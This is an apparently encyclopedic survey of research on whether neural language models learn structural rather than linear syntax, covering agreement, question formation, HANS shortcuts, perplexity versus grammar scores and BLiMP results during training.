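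| Some patients who dislike Kendra … | negotiate | negotiate | negotiate | negotiates |
| The lawyer knows that some patients who dislike Kendra … | negotiates | negotiate | negotiate | negotiates |
| Some patients who Kendra dislikes … | negotiate | negotiates | negotiate | negotiates |
| Some patients of the doctor who dislike Kendra … | negotiate | negotiate | negotiates | negotiates |
| The lawyer knows that some patients of the doctor who Kendra dislikes … | negotiates | negotiates | negotiates | negotiates |

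Each of the three middle openings makes one of the rules fail, and the last makes all of them fail. The middle ones are still useful because they show which rule a failing model may be following. People would probably make some mistakes on the last opening because it is long, so human scores are needed for comparison.

A model that always chose a plural verb would get all five right, so each opening needs a counterpart with singular and plural swapped, such as "The lawyers know that the patient of the doctors who the nurses dislike …", where the correct verb is "negotiates". A model that chose a plural verb whenever the sentence contained a plural noun would also fail on this counterpart.

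Even then, some linear rules get all five openings and the reversed example right. One such rule matches the verb to the first noun after "that", or to the first noun in the sentence if there is no "that". It fails on "The patients that the doctor likes …" because the first noun after "that" is "doctor", but someone could add an exception for that sentence. Linear rules become more complicated with each new sentence type, while the rule "agree with the head of the subject" stays the same.

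## Which rule does a network learn when its training data fit two?

A network whose training data fit two rules may learn either of them, depending on its design, what it is trained to predict and how varied the sentences are. Two copies of the same network can learn different rules because they started from different random numbers. Researchers study this by leaving out of the training data every example on which a linear and a structural rule disagree, then testing the network on those examples.

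Because the training data fit both rules, the network's answers show its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of someone who learns that a blue triangle is a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", and only the learner's next guess shows which meaning they chose.

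### Moving the right auxiliary

The standard case is the English yes/no question. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" when the auxiliary (the helping verb "can") moves to the front. A linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", gives this result, and so does a structural rule, "move the main verb's auxiliary". The rules disagree when the subject contains a clause with an auxiliary of its own, as in "My walrus that will eat can giggle":

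- Structural rule: "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?"
- Linear rule: "\*Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

Chomsky argued that children must be born with a constraint that excludes linear rules, because they all learn the structural rule even though they may never hear a question like the first one. This is the best-known argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and critics dispute both that such questions are rare and that the constraint is needed.

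In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested whether networks without such a constraint would learn the structural rule anyway. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a fragment of English with 66 words. The networks learned to copy some sentences and turn others into questions, and a marker at the end of each sentence indicated which task to do.

| Sentence type | Copying | Forming a question |
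|---|---|---|
| The newt can confuse my yak. | In training | In training |
| The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep. | In training | In training |
| The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak. | In training | Only in the final test |

Copying the third type matters because a network trained without relative clauses on subjects could reasonably infer that English doesn't allow them. The second type rules out another shortcut, "move the last auxiliary", which would wrongly pick "will".

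One version of the fragment used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which are the same for singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which have to agree with the subject. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the second auxiliary agrees with "walruses" although "newt" is closer. Such sentences are indirect evidence that English has structural rules, but they don't show how to form a question.

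Each network had an encoder, which reads the sentence, and a decoder, which writes the output. McCoy and colleagues built them from simple recurrent networks like Elman's, LSTMs, or GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). They tried each type with and without attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's earlier states. They trained each design 100 times on each version of the fragment, for a total of 1,200 networks.

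Five of the six designs got over 94% of new sentences of the trained types exactly right. On the withheld questions, McCoy and colleagues looked only at the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart when the two auxiliaries differ. Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred to move the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most of the LSTMs almost always moved the first auxiliary. Adding agreement to the language made all six designs more likely to choose the main auxiliary.

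Results also varied widely between networks with the same design. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one was almost perfect, so a researcher who had trained only one network could have reported either result.

Scoring only the first word also makes the best design, GRUs with attention, look better than it was. These networks produced only about 3% of the withheld questions without a mistake. In 21% of their outputs, they put the correct auxiliary at the front but also left it in its original place, as in "could his newt who can giggle could swim", which is a common error in children. In another 24%, they put the correct auxiliary at the front but deleted the wrong one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". This error never appeared in the 1987 study of children that McCoy and colleagues used for comparison.

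### A preference for one task or for structure?

A network might prefer the main auxiliary for a reason specific to questions, so the 2020 study added a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that matches the verb to the most recent noun instead of the subject will write "swim". The training data again included only sentences for which both rules give the same verb.

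The table shows how often each design followed the structural rule, as a median over 100 copies. Content-based attention selects positions using what they contain, while location-based attention selects them without that information.

| Design | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, with or without attention | 1–5% | 0–4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
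| GRU, content-based attention | 17% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU with phrases marked by brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped GRU, same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

The GRU succeeded on questions but not on tense, so it had no general preference for structure. Only the tree-shaped network had such a preference. It combines words phrase by phrase, following a tree that the researchers supply, instead of reading from left to right. Marking the same phrases with brackets in the text did not produce this preference, and neither did giving a tree-shaped network the wrong trees.

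The tree-shaped network could also learn linear rules. When the training data clearly supported one rule for forming questions, it and the ordinary GRU both learned that rule, whether linear or structural, and got the first word of the question right every time. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network trained on text alone might need built-in syntactic structure to generalise as people do.

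### Predicting the whole sentence

Four years later, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) got structural generalisation from networks without built-in trees by training them as language models. These networks learned to predict every word, including those of the original statement, whereas earlier experiments had trained networks to predict only the output, such as the finished question.

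Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on five tasks, including questions in English and German, with five training objectives. Only language modelling led to strong structural generalisation on every task. On English questions, the five copies trained this way averaged about 75%, and some reached 100%. The transformers learned the training examples perfectly long before they handled the withheld type, so stopping early would have given the opposite result. A GRU trained as a language model also learned the structural rule for questions.

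Why should predicting every word favour structure? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a structural grammar can be the simplest description of all the sentences together, even if "move the first auxiliary" is simpler as a rule for questions. They tested this on agreement by scoring possible grammars with Bayes' rule:

$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G) \, P(G)$

Here $P(D \mid G)$ measures how well grammar $G$ fits the data $D$, and $P(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The table gives the logarithms of these probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better and the total is the sum of the other two numbers.

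| Grammar | Sentence patterns in training | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 120 | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | 120 | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| Any category can follow any other | 120 | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |
| Structural | 12 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | 12 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Any category can follow any other | 12 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the structural grammar wins because it needs 38 rules, compared with 63 for the linear one. With 12 patterns, a grammar with almost no structure wins. Transformers trained on 120 patterns likewise chose the structurally correct verb almost every time, while those trained on 12 showed no preference between the rules, although both training sets had 50,000 sentences. This shows that the variety of training sentences can matter when their number stays the same, though two datasets can't establish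 a general law.

A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it got 30% of the withheld questions right, and switched off some of its attention heads (the components that set how much weight each earlier word gets) without changing anything else. With one set of heads left on, the network got 100% right, and with another it got 0%, as the linear rule would. They could still find both sets late in training, when the full network mostly followed the structural rule.

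### The sentences children hear

These experiments used invented fragments with many relative clauses. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) instead trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words that adults had said to children. The networks predicted this text well, with a perplexity of about 20, compared with 24.4 for a 5-gram model.

Yedetore and colleagues then gave the networks six versions of each question to choose from. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both types of network most often preferred versions like "\*Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", and the correct version was their second-rarest choice. Two of the six versions move the main auxiliary and leave the relative clause intact. The LSTMs chose one of these 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with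 33% for random guessing.

In a second experiment, the networks were trained on 10,870 real examples to turn statements into questions. They chose the right first word almost every time in new examples from the same source. When the linear and structural rules gave different answers, they followed the linear rule more often, but neither rule consistently. With some pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually started the question with the same word, regardless of that word's position in the statement. A test with only a "linear" and a "structural" answer would not have shown this.

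Training a network on language modelling therefore doesn't guarantee that it learns a structural rule. Yedetore and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models trained on large Internet corpora did well on yes/no questions, although those studies used different designs and tests. The type of text may partly explain the difference, since sentences average about 5 words in the speech to children and 25 in Wikipedia. If Ahuja and colleagues are right about the effect of variety, a network trained on short, simple sentences would be less likely to learn a structural grammar.

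### Do different tests agree about the same models?

Researchers have since tested many small models on several benchmarks. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) presents *PoSH-BENCH*, a set of minimal pairs covering question formation, islands, reflexive pronouns and the contraction "wanna". English speakers can ask "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "\*Who do you wanna laugh?" One of the question-formation pairs is "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "\*Did the man who the boy see will leave?"

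*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) collects published scores for models trained on 100 million words or fewer. The table shows some of these scores. All rows but the last are for small models that share GPT-2's design. Chance is 50% on both benchmarks.

| Training text | Words | BLiMP | PoSH-BENCH | Question formation |
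|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 4.3 million | 61% | – | – |
| Wikipedia | 4.3 million | 61% | – | – |
| BabyLM mixture | 10 million | 66% | – | – |
| BabyLM mixture | 100 million | 75% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues' mixture | 10 million | – | 65% | Near chance |
| Yang and colleagues' mixture | 50 million | – | 69% | Near chance |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | – | 49% | Near chance |
| Speech to children (Yedetore and colleagues' transformer) | 9.6 million | – | – | Mostly linear |

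(BabyLM is a yearly competition to train models on roughly the amount of text a child hears. Both mixtures combine transcribed speech with simple written texts.)

Because of the gaps in the table, the three tests can't be compared on a single trained model. Bazin and colleagues write that accuracy drops on the phenomena in PoSH-BENCH, but the best BLiMP scores come from models of another design. When trained on 10 million words, the GPT-2 design scores 66% on BLiMP and 65% on PoSH-BENCH, a drop of only one percentage point. The overall PoSH-BENCH score doesn't reveal the near-chance results on question formation.

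The apparent effect of the training text also differs between benchmarks. Speech to children and Wikipedia led to the same BLiMP score, but on PoSH-BENCH a child-oriented mixture led to a score 16 points higher than Wikipedia did. The two comparisons used different amounts and kinds of text, so they don't directly contradict each other.

The clearest disagreement between two tests of the same networks comes from Yedetore and colleagues, whose networks did well on many of the phenomena in Zorro, the benchmark with a child's vocabulary, but failed on questions. Questions may be harder to learn, or choosing among six versions may be harder than choosing between two. Either way, a good score on a general benchmark did not predict which rule these networks would use for questions.

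The two 2026 papers draw different conclusions about children partly because they set different standards. Yang and colleagues look for better-than-chance sensitivity to structure, and take their results as evidence against the claim that inborn syntax is the only way to acquire it. They also find that their networks learn less efficiently than children. Bazin and colleagues look for scores near 90%, close to the human level on BLiMP, and conclude that the models' results have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, though they add that this failure doesn't prove the argument right. They also point out that networks usually go through their training text several times, so a model trained on 100 million words ten times has processed a billion.

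### The same problem outside grammar

Training data can favour a shortcut in any task. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models relied mostly on whether the two sentences shared words. They used templates to build a test called HANS. In half of its 30,000 examples, one of three shortcuts gives the wrong answer.

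The last column of the table shows how many examples in MNLI, a standard training set, supported each shortcut and how many contradicted it. Each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

| The model says "implied" if the second sentence… | First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Support / contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
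| Is an unbroken part of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Is a complete phrase or clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Unlike the training data in the question experiments, MNLI contains a little evidence against the simpler rule, here the word-overlap shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer in 89% of the MNLI examples to which it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could explain them away with another shortcut.

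McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: one that ignored word order, one based on an LSTM, one that followed a supplied tree, and BERT. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Because BERT had done very well on Goldberg's agreement tests, McCoy and colleagues blamed the training set more than BERT's ability to represent syntax.

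These figures describe models from 2019 that learned the task from one dataset, MNLI. They can't be applied to today's language models, which learn from far more varied text and can do the task without training on MNLI.

### Does training on hard cases change the rule?

An obvious remedy is to train on sentences where the shortcut fails. Linzen and colleagues tried this in 2016 by retraining their number-prediction network only on sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. Errors on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, even though the new training set had about 45,000 sentences instead of 121,500. Errors on sentences with more attractors fell slightly. The same change made a network trained to judge grammaticality slightly worse. Linzen and colleagues called the improvement quantitative rather than qualitative, because it carried over only weakly to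 sentences harder than those in training.

In *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well?*, Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020) trained some networks only on sentences with attractors and others on the same number of ordinary sentences (97,842). The table shows the accuracy of their LSTMs by number of attractors.

| LSTM trained as | Training sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
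|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Ordinary | 98% | 91% | 84% | 78% |
| Language model | Attractors only | 89% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Grammaticality judge | Ordinary | 97% | 93% | 87% | 82% |
| Grammaticality judge | Attractors only | 60% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The networks trained on hard sentences became worse at easy ones. A network that had learned to agree with the head of the subject should do at least as well on sentences without attractors as on sentences with them. Over 30% of the intervening nouns in the training sentences had the same number as the subject, so the networks had not simply learned to disagree with the nearest noun either. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a subtler shortcut suited to their training sentences. In ordinary text, where about 93% of sentences have no attractor, the language model's overall accuracy would fall from about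 97% to 90%.

Adding hard sentences to easy ones is different from replacing the easy ones. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that fit only the structural rule to their 100,000 ambiguous examples. The transformer then learned the structural rule perfectly within a few thousand training steps, and they could no longer find a set of attention heads that followed the linear rule. Adding examples like those in HANS to MNLI also reduced the models' errors on HANS.

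Evidence about one construction doesn't necessarily help a network with another, though. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on questions and tense together. Unambiguous tense examples raised how often it followed the structural rule on questions only from 1% to 9%, and unambiguous questions raised the figure for tense from 4% to 17%. When the researchers added auxiliaries to the tense sentences to make them look more like the questions, the figure for tense rose to 99%. But the question data then contained sentences that directly showed the right agreement, so the GRU may have copied that pattern instead of learning a general rule about structure.

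Adding the withheld type of sentence to the training data also changes what the test measures, because a correct answer no longer shows which rule the network prefers when the training data fit both. To find that out, researchers have to withhold another type of sentence on which the rules disagree.

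## Does better prediction of text bring better grammar?

Better prediction of text usually goes with better grammar when models share a design and training text, but it is an unreliable guide when they don't. Perplexity measures prediction averaged over every word in a text, and few of those words depend on a difficult grammatical rule. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well and get very different scores on targeted tests.

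### Where prediction and grammar improve together

Gulordava and colleagues trained 68 LSTMs in each of four languages while searching for good settings, such as network size and learning rate. The LSTMs with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate on long-distance agreement. The correlation ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English, so perplexity accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy in Hebrew and 61% in English. They took this as a sign that learning abstract syntax is a natural part of learning to predict text.

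Marvin and Linzen found the same order in the three models they tested. The last column averages their 15 constructions, counting each equally.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 157.5 | 52% |
| LSTM | 78.65 | 68% |
| LSTM also trained to label words with grammatical categories | 61.10 | 75% |

Marvin and Linzen called this outcome unsatisfying because they had wanted to separate perplexity from grammar. They had expected it, though, since each model had more information than the one before. The match between perplexity and grammar was still not perfect, as the LSTM with the grammatical labels did worse than the other LSTM on agreement after verbs like "knew" (93% compared with 99%).

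Better agreement probably explains little of the drop in perplexity in these results. About 5% of Wikipedia sentences have an attractor, and the average sentence has about 25 words, so roughly one word in 500 is a verb that has to agree across an attractor. If a model gives each of these verbs only a quarter of the probability it should, that adds 2 bits of surprisal per verb. Averaged over 500 words, this is 0.004 bits per word, which raises a perplexity of 50 to only 50.14. A longer memory or better training settings more likely improved both scores.

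### Where they come apart

*The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) compared an LSTM with a transformer on the agreement sentences from 2016. Both networks had four layers and 128 units and learned from the same text. In the first version of the paper, the transformer had the better perplexity (71.39 versus 75.17), but the LSTM was more accurate on agreement. The LSTM's lead grew with the number of attractors and the distance between subject and verb. According to Marvin and Linzen, the transformer made three times as many errors on the difficult sentences.

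The transformer's advantage in perplexity amounts to about 0.074 bits per word. If one word in 500 is a verb after an attractor, the transformer would need an extra 37 bits of loss on each of those verbs to cancel out that advantage, but a difference of 1 bit can be enough for a model to get the verb wrong.

Tran and colleagues suggested that an LSTM learns structure better because it has to compress everything it has read into one state, and they concluded that recurrence matters for hierarchical structure. Later transformers, such as the BERT models that Goldberg tested, did very well on the same kind of sentence, so the conclusion doesn't hold for transformers in general. Tran and colleagues also compared only one small network of each type, so the training settings could explain part of their result. The result still shows that a model with better perplexity can be worse at agreement.

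#### Five designs and four amounts of text

Hu and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2020, training five types of model on four amounts of news text and testing all 20 combinations on 34 sets of sentences, or test suites. The suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in an introductory syntax textbook. Most require a model to get several comparisons right at once, so random guessing would succeed only about 25% of the time. The suites are also the basis of SyntaxGym, an online platform for running targeted tests.

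Two of the models were designed to favour phrase structure. The ordered-neurons LSTM has a built-in bias towards hierarchy. The recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, predicts the phrases of a sentence along with its words, and learns from text that a parser has analysed. The table gives each model's perplexity by the number of tokens in its training text.

| Model | 1 million | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
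|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| Transformer (GPT-2 design) | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |

The RNNG had a worse perplexity than the ordinary LSTM with every amount of training text, yet it scored clearly higher on the grammar tests. It did about as well on them as Google's large LSTM, which had learned from far more text. The transformer had the best perplexity and grammar scores with the two larger amounts of text, but the worst of the neural models with the two smaller amounts. For the other neural models, Hu and colleagues found no simple relationship between perplexity and grammar scores.

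Perplexities in different columns are not strictly comparable, because models with more training text also had larger vocabularies. The transformer also had the advantage of splitting words into pieces with the original GPT-2's list, which OpenAI had built from far more text. In preliminary tests, transformers trained on whole words still had good perplexity, but their grammar scores were much lower.

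The grammar score also measures more than grammaticality. Six of the 34 suites use garden-path sentences, such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". The sentence is grammatical, but readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and are then surprised by "found". A model passes if its surprisal at "found" falls when the sentence is reworded to remove the ambiguity, as a person's difficulty would. A model could correctly classify the sentence as grammatical and still fail this test.

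Hu and colleagues found that a model's design affected its grammar score more than the amount of text did. They also reported that their transformers matched the original GPT-2 with less than 1% of its training text, and inferred that more text brings diminishing returns. Later results from some of the same researchers don't support that inference.

#### The same transformer, with and without phrase structure

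*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (Qian, Naseem and colleagues, 2021) compares three versions of a transformer that share a basic design but learn differently. The first, an ordinary version, learned only to predict words. The second learned to predict both words and instructions for building the sentence's phrase structure, such as "open a noun phrase" and "close the phrase". The third did the same, but with some attention heads restricted so that one could use only the current phrase and another only what came before that phrase.

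The table shows accuracy on Hu and colleagues' suites and on a tenth of BLiMP. The first three models trained on the larger of two news datasets, which has a little over 40 million tokens.

| Model | Hu and colleagues' suites | BLiMP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 66.5% | 70.8% |
| Words and phrases | 72.3% | 75.1% |
| Words and phrases, restricted attention | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Original GPT-2, small version | 80.8% | 82.7% |

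The first three models had very similar perplexities, but their scores on the suites differed by up to 8 points. The perplexity comparison is approximate because, for the models that predict phrases, Qian and colleagues used only the correct structure of each sentence instead of adding up the probabilities of all possible structures. Learning about phrases helped most with agreement, polarity items and garden-path sentences. It seemed to hurt slightly on some other tests, including whether a model expects a main clause after an opening clause that starts with a word like "although".

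The original GPT-2 beat the words-only transformer by 14 points on the suites, although the two have the same design and split words in the same way. In 2020, Hu and colleagues had found almost no difference in the same comparison. The two teams trained their transformers with different settings, which may explain why their results differ. Still, the later result suggests that training on more text improves grammar.

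### What reconciles the results?

The results differ mostly because the researchers compared different sets of models. Gulordava and colleagues compared LSTMs trained on the same text with different settings. A wide search for settings is bound to include some that work badly, and badly trained networks tend to be worse at everything, which alone would produce a correlation. Marvin and Linzen's models differed in design, but their perplexities also differed by a factor of 2.6, and the model at one end of the range had no useful memory beyond five words.

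Tran and colleagues' models differed by only 5% in perplexity. Such a small advantage can come from things that have little to do with grammar, such as better predicting which words often occur together. A difference in design can also outweigh a larger gap. The RNNG was better at grammar than the LSTM even though its perplexity was 22% worse. Perplexity is therefore reasonable for choosing between versions of one model, but poor for deciding which of two designs is better at grammar.

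Larger models trained on more text generally have lower perplexity and tend to have higher average grammar scores. But the gains differ greatly between rules. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that Renduchintala and Bhatia trained on 100 million tokens scored 74.8% on BLiMP. With 10 billion tokens, the score rose to 80.1%, and Llama 3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion, scored 84.2%. On pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticised" and "\*It's herself who criticised Karen", however, the three models scored 37.2%, 36.2% and 49.6%. During the 10-billion-token run, accuracy on this contrast rose at first and then gradually fell.

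*BLiMPPI* reports a similar result for polarity items. Versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion parameters did no better than the smallest single-language Goldfish models, each trained on 100 megabytes of text. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did better than both groups.

### Grammar can get worse during training

Michaelov and Arnett followed small transformers through training. When the models began matching the verb to the nearest noun, they got worse at choosing "is" after openings like "the athlete near the bikes". Perplexity normally falls quickly at this stage of training, so a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at a particular kind of sentence. Matching the nearest noun helps prediction because the subject is usually right next to the verb.

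The kind of sentence on which accuracy fell depended on which form of the verb was more common in the training text. With "is", which occurs about 2.5 times as often as "are", accuracy fell after a singular subject and a plural attractor. With verbs like "admire", which occurs about nine times as often as "admires", it fell after a plural subject and a singular attractor. Averaging over both verbs would hide these errors even more than averaging over one.

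These drops came later for verbs like "admires" that the models split into two tokens. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models learn first how common each token is, then which token tends to follow which, and then longer sequences. A model has to look back two tokens instead of one to connect a noun to the second half of "admires", which would explain the delay. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models were counting short sequences or had a more general ability that extended to longer contexts.

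#### Errors that stay

These models eventually recovered from their early errors, but that doesn't always happen. For *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor trained a small version of OPT, a transformer design from Meta, on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP at successive stages. They sorted BLiMP's 67 paradigms by whether the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentences had lower perplexity early and late in training.

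| Early in training | Late in training | Paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the grammatical sentences | Prefers the grammatical sentences | 34 |
| Prefers the ungrammatical sentences | Prefers the grammatical sentences | 9 |
| Prefers the ungrammatical sentences | Prefers the ungrammatical sentences | 24 |
| Prefers the grammatical sentences | Prefers the ungrammatical sentences | 0 |

In one of the 24 paradigms, the preference became correct by the end of training. The remaining 23 make up about a third of BLiMP. The wrong preferences appeared about as early as the right ones.

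Manna and colleagues propose that the model gets stuck because it begins by learning which words follow each other. Their example is "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "\*Patrick is about to talk to". The second sentence is wrong because "talk to" has no object. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that uses pairs of adjacent words will rate the wrong sentence as much more likely. The evidence that the sentence is wrong comes only at its end, and the model must connect words that are far apart to use it.

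The researchers judged that word pairs explain 12 of the 14 persistent failures they could use to test the idea, and all 30 of the usable early successes. However, they made these judgments by hand, knowing which sentences the model had preferred, and had not yet built a word-pair model to check them. They excluded five other failures because the sentences were odd or poorly matched, as in "Robert has saluted" and "\*Robert has gone to", where "gone to" is a very common phrase.

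There are also reasons to doubt that the model was stuck. Manna and colleagues compared the total perplexity of all the grammatical sentences in a paradigm with that of the ungrammatical ones, so a few sentences with extremely high perplexity could decide the result. According to their listed settings, the learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 32,000 training steps, but they last tested the model at step 30,800. More training might have corrected more of the errors.

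The GPT-2 that Renduchintala and Bhatia trained on 100 million tokens is almost exactly the same size as OPT, and it scored below 50% on only nine paradigms. OPT failed on 23, including eight of those nine. On the other 15, GPT-2 scored between 51% and 98.5%. A model of this size can therefore avoid many of OPT's failures, but the eight shared failures look like a more general problem.

### Adding the missing sentences

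Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the GPT-2 model failed on the nine paradigms because it had seen too few examples. For each paradigm, they replaced 1% of the training text and trained a new model from scratch. A larger language model wrote the replacement documents in many genres, from legal writing to children's stories. They told it to include a sentence with the right structure in each document and not to mention grammar. The million replacement tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences, all grammatical.

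They also trained models with smaller amounts of targeted text, and a control model with 1% synthetic text not aimed at any paradigm. The examples in the table illustrate each contrast and are not from the benchmark. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Contrast | Original | Control | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctors who Karla respects have ever complained. / \*The doctors who only Karla respects have ever complained. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
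| Every guest was there eating. / \*There was every guest eating. | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| Ann knew who/\*that the guests that liked Tom invited. | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| Has Ann ever smiled? / \*Ann has ever smiled. | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| It's herself who Karen criticised. / \*It's herself who criticised Karen. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Who does Ann's teasing Tom annoy? / \*Who does Ann's teasing annoy Tom? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
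| Ann had read which book? / \*Which had Ann read book? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| Which books had Ann bought and Tom sold? / \*Which had Ann bought books and Tom sold? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| The women who know Alice helped themselves/\*herself. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

With 1% of targeted text, accuracy rose on eight of the nine paradigms, by between 11.8 and 48.5 points, but it remained far from perfect on all eight. Accuracy was still below 50% on two of them, so close to 50% on another two that the difference could be chance, and between 62.4% and 78.9% on the other four.

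#### Missing evidence or teaching to the test?

Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a lack of data was the main obstacle for the eight paradigms. Two results support this conclusion. Synthetic text in general did not bring the same gains in the control model, and some contrasts needed only a few examples. About 30 sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticised" raised accuracy on that contrast from 37.2% to 72.3%. With 1% of targeted text, the small GPT-2 beat Llama 3 70B on it by 29 points, so the small model's design can't have prevented it from preferring the grammatical sentence.

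But the added sentences followed the same patterns as the grammatical half of the test. After training on 3,000 sentences that begin like "Only the doctors who…", a model will assign that opening a higher probability, regardless of what it has learned about "ever". Because BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, this alone could raise the score.

A model that had learned a rule should also improve on other sentences that depend on it. One BLiMP paradigm tests nearly the same rule as the contrast with "only", but uses "not". The control model scored 46.9% on it, and the model trained with the "only" sentences scored 49.4%. The targeted text for "who" and "that" in long sentences raised accuracy on those sentences from 24.6% to 41.2%. On the shorter version of the same contrast, the control model scored 51.2% and the model trained with the targeted text scored 51.9%.

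Some scores rose on paradigms that the added text did not target, and Renduchintala and Bhatia take this as a sign that related rules benefit. However, the largest changes often involve unrelated rules. Accuracy on the contrast with "only" rose to about 45% when the added text targeted sentences like "Every guest was there eating", which have nothing to do with "ever". Accuracy on that contrast was also lower with 0.1% of targeted text than with 0.01%. Such erratic differences may come from the random starting point of each training run, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance.

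The gains therefore look more like new familiarity with particular sentence patterns than knowledge of general rules. The experiment still has value, since a child or a model needs some evidence about a construction to learn it, though that evidence can be indirect. In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues removed direct examples of the constructions they were testing. Their transformers still scored above chance overall, while the LSTMs and 5-gram models failed to generalise to all the constructions. But even after 100 million words, the transformers stayed close to chance on questions with an object relative clause.

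## Should a model be asked for a judgment or measured?

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. Measuring a model's probabilities shows which grammatical patterns its predictions follow, while asking for a judgment shows what it will tell a user about a sentence. The two methods can give very different results on much the same sentences, which is how the dispute over probability thresholds began. That dispute also drew attention to the fact that researchers have often given models and people different versions of the same test, which is a problem when comparing their results.

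### The 2023 experiment

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT. They chose eight phenomena, including agreement with an attractor, polarity items, the order of adverbs, and centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. They used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. One ungrammatical sentence had three subjects (a trophy, an athlete and a restaurant) but verbs for only two.

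Each model answered the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, for 2,400 answers in all. Eighty native speakers, ten for each phenomenon, also judged every sentence in their set ten times.

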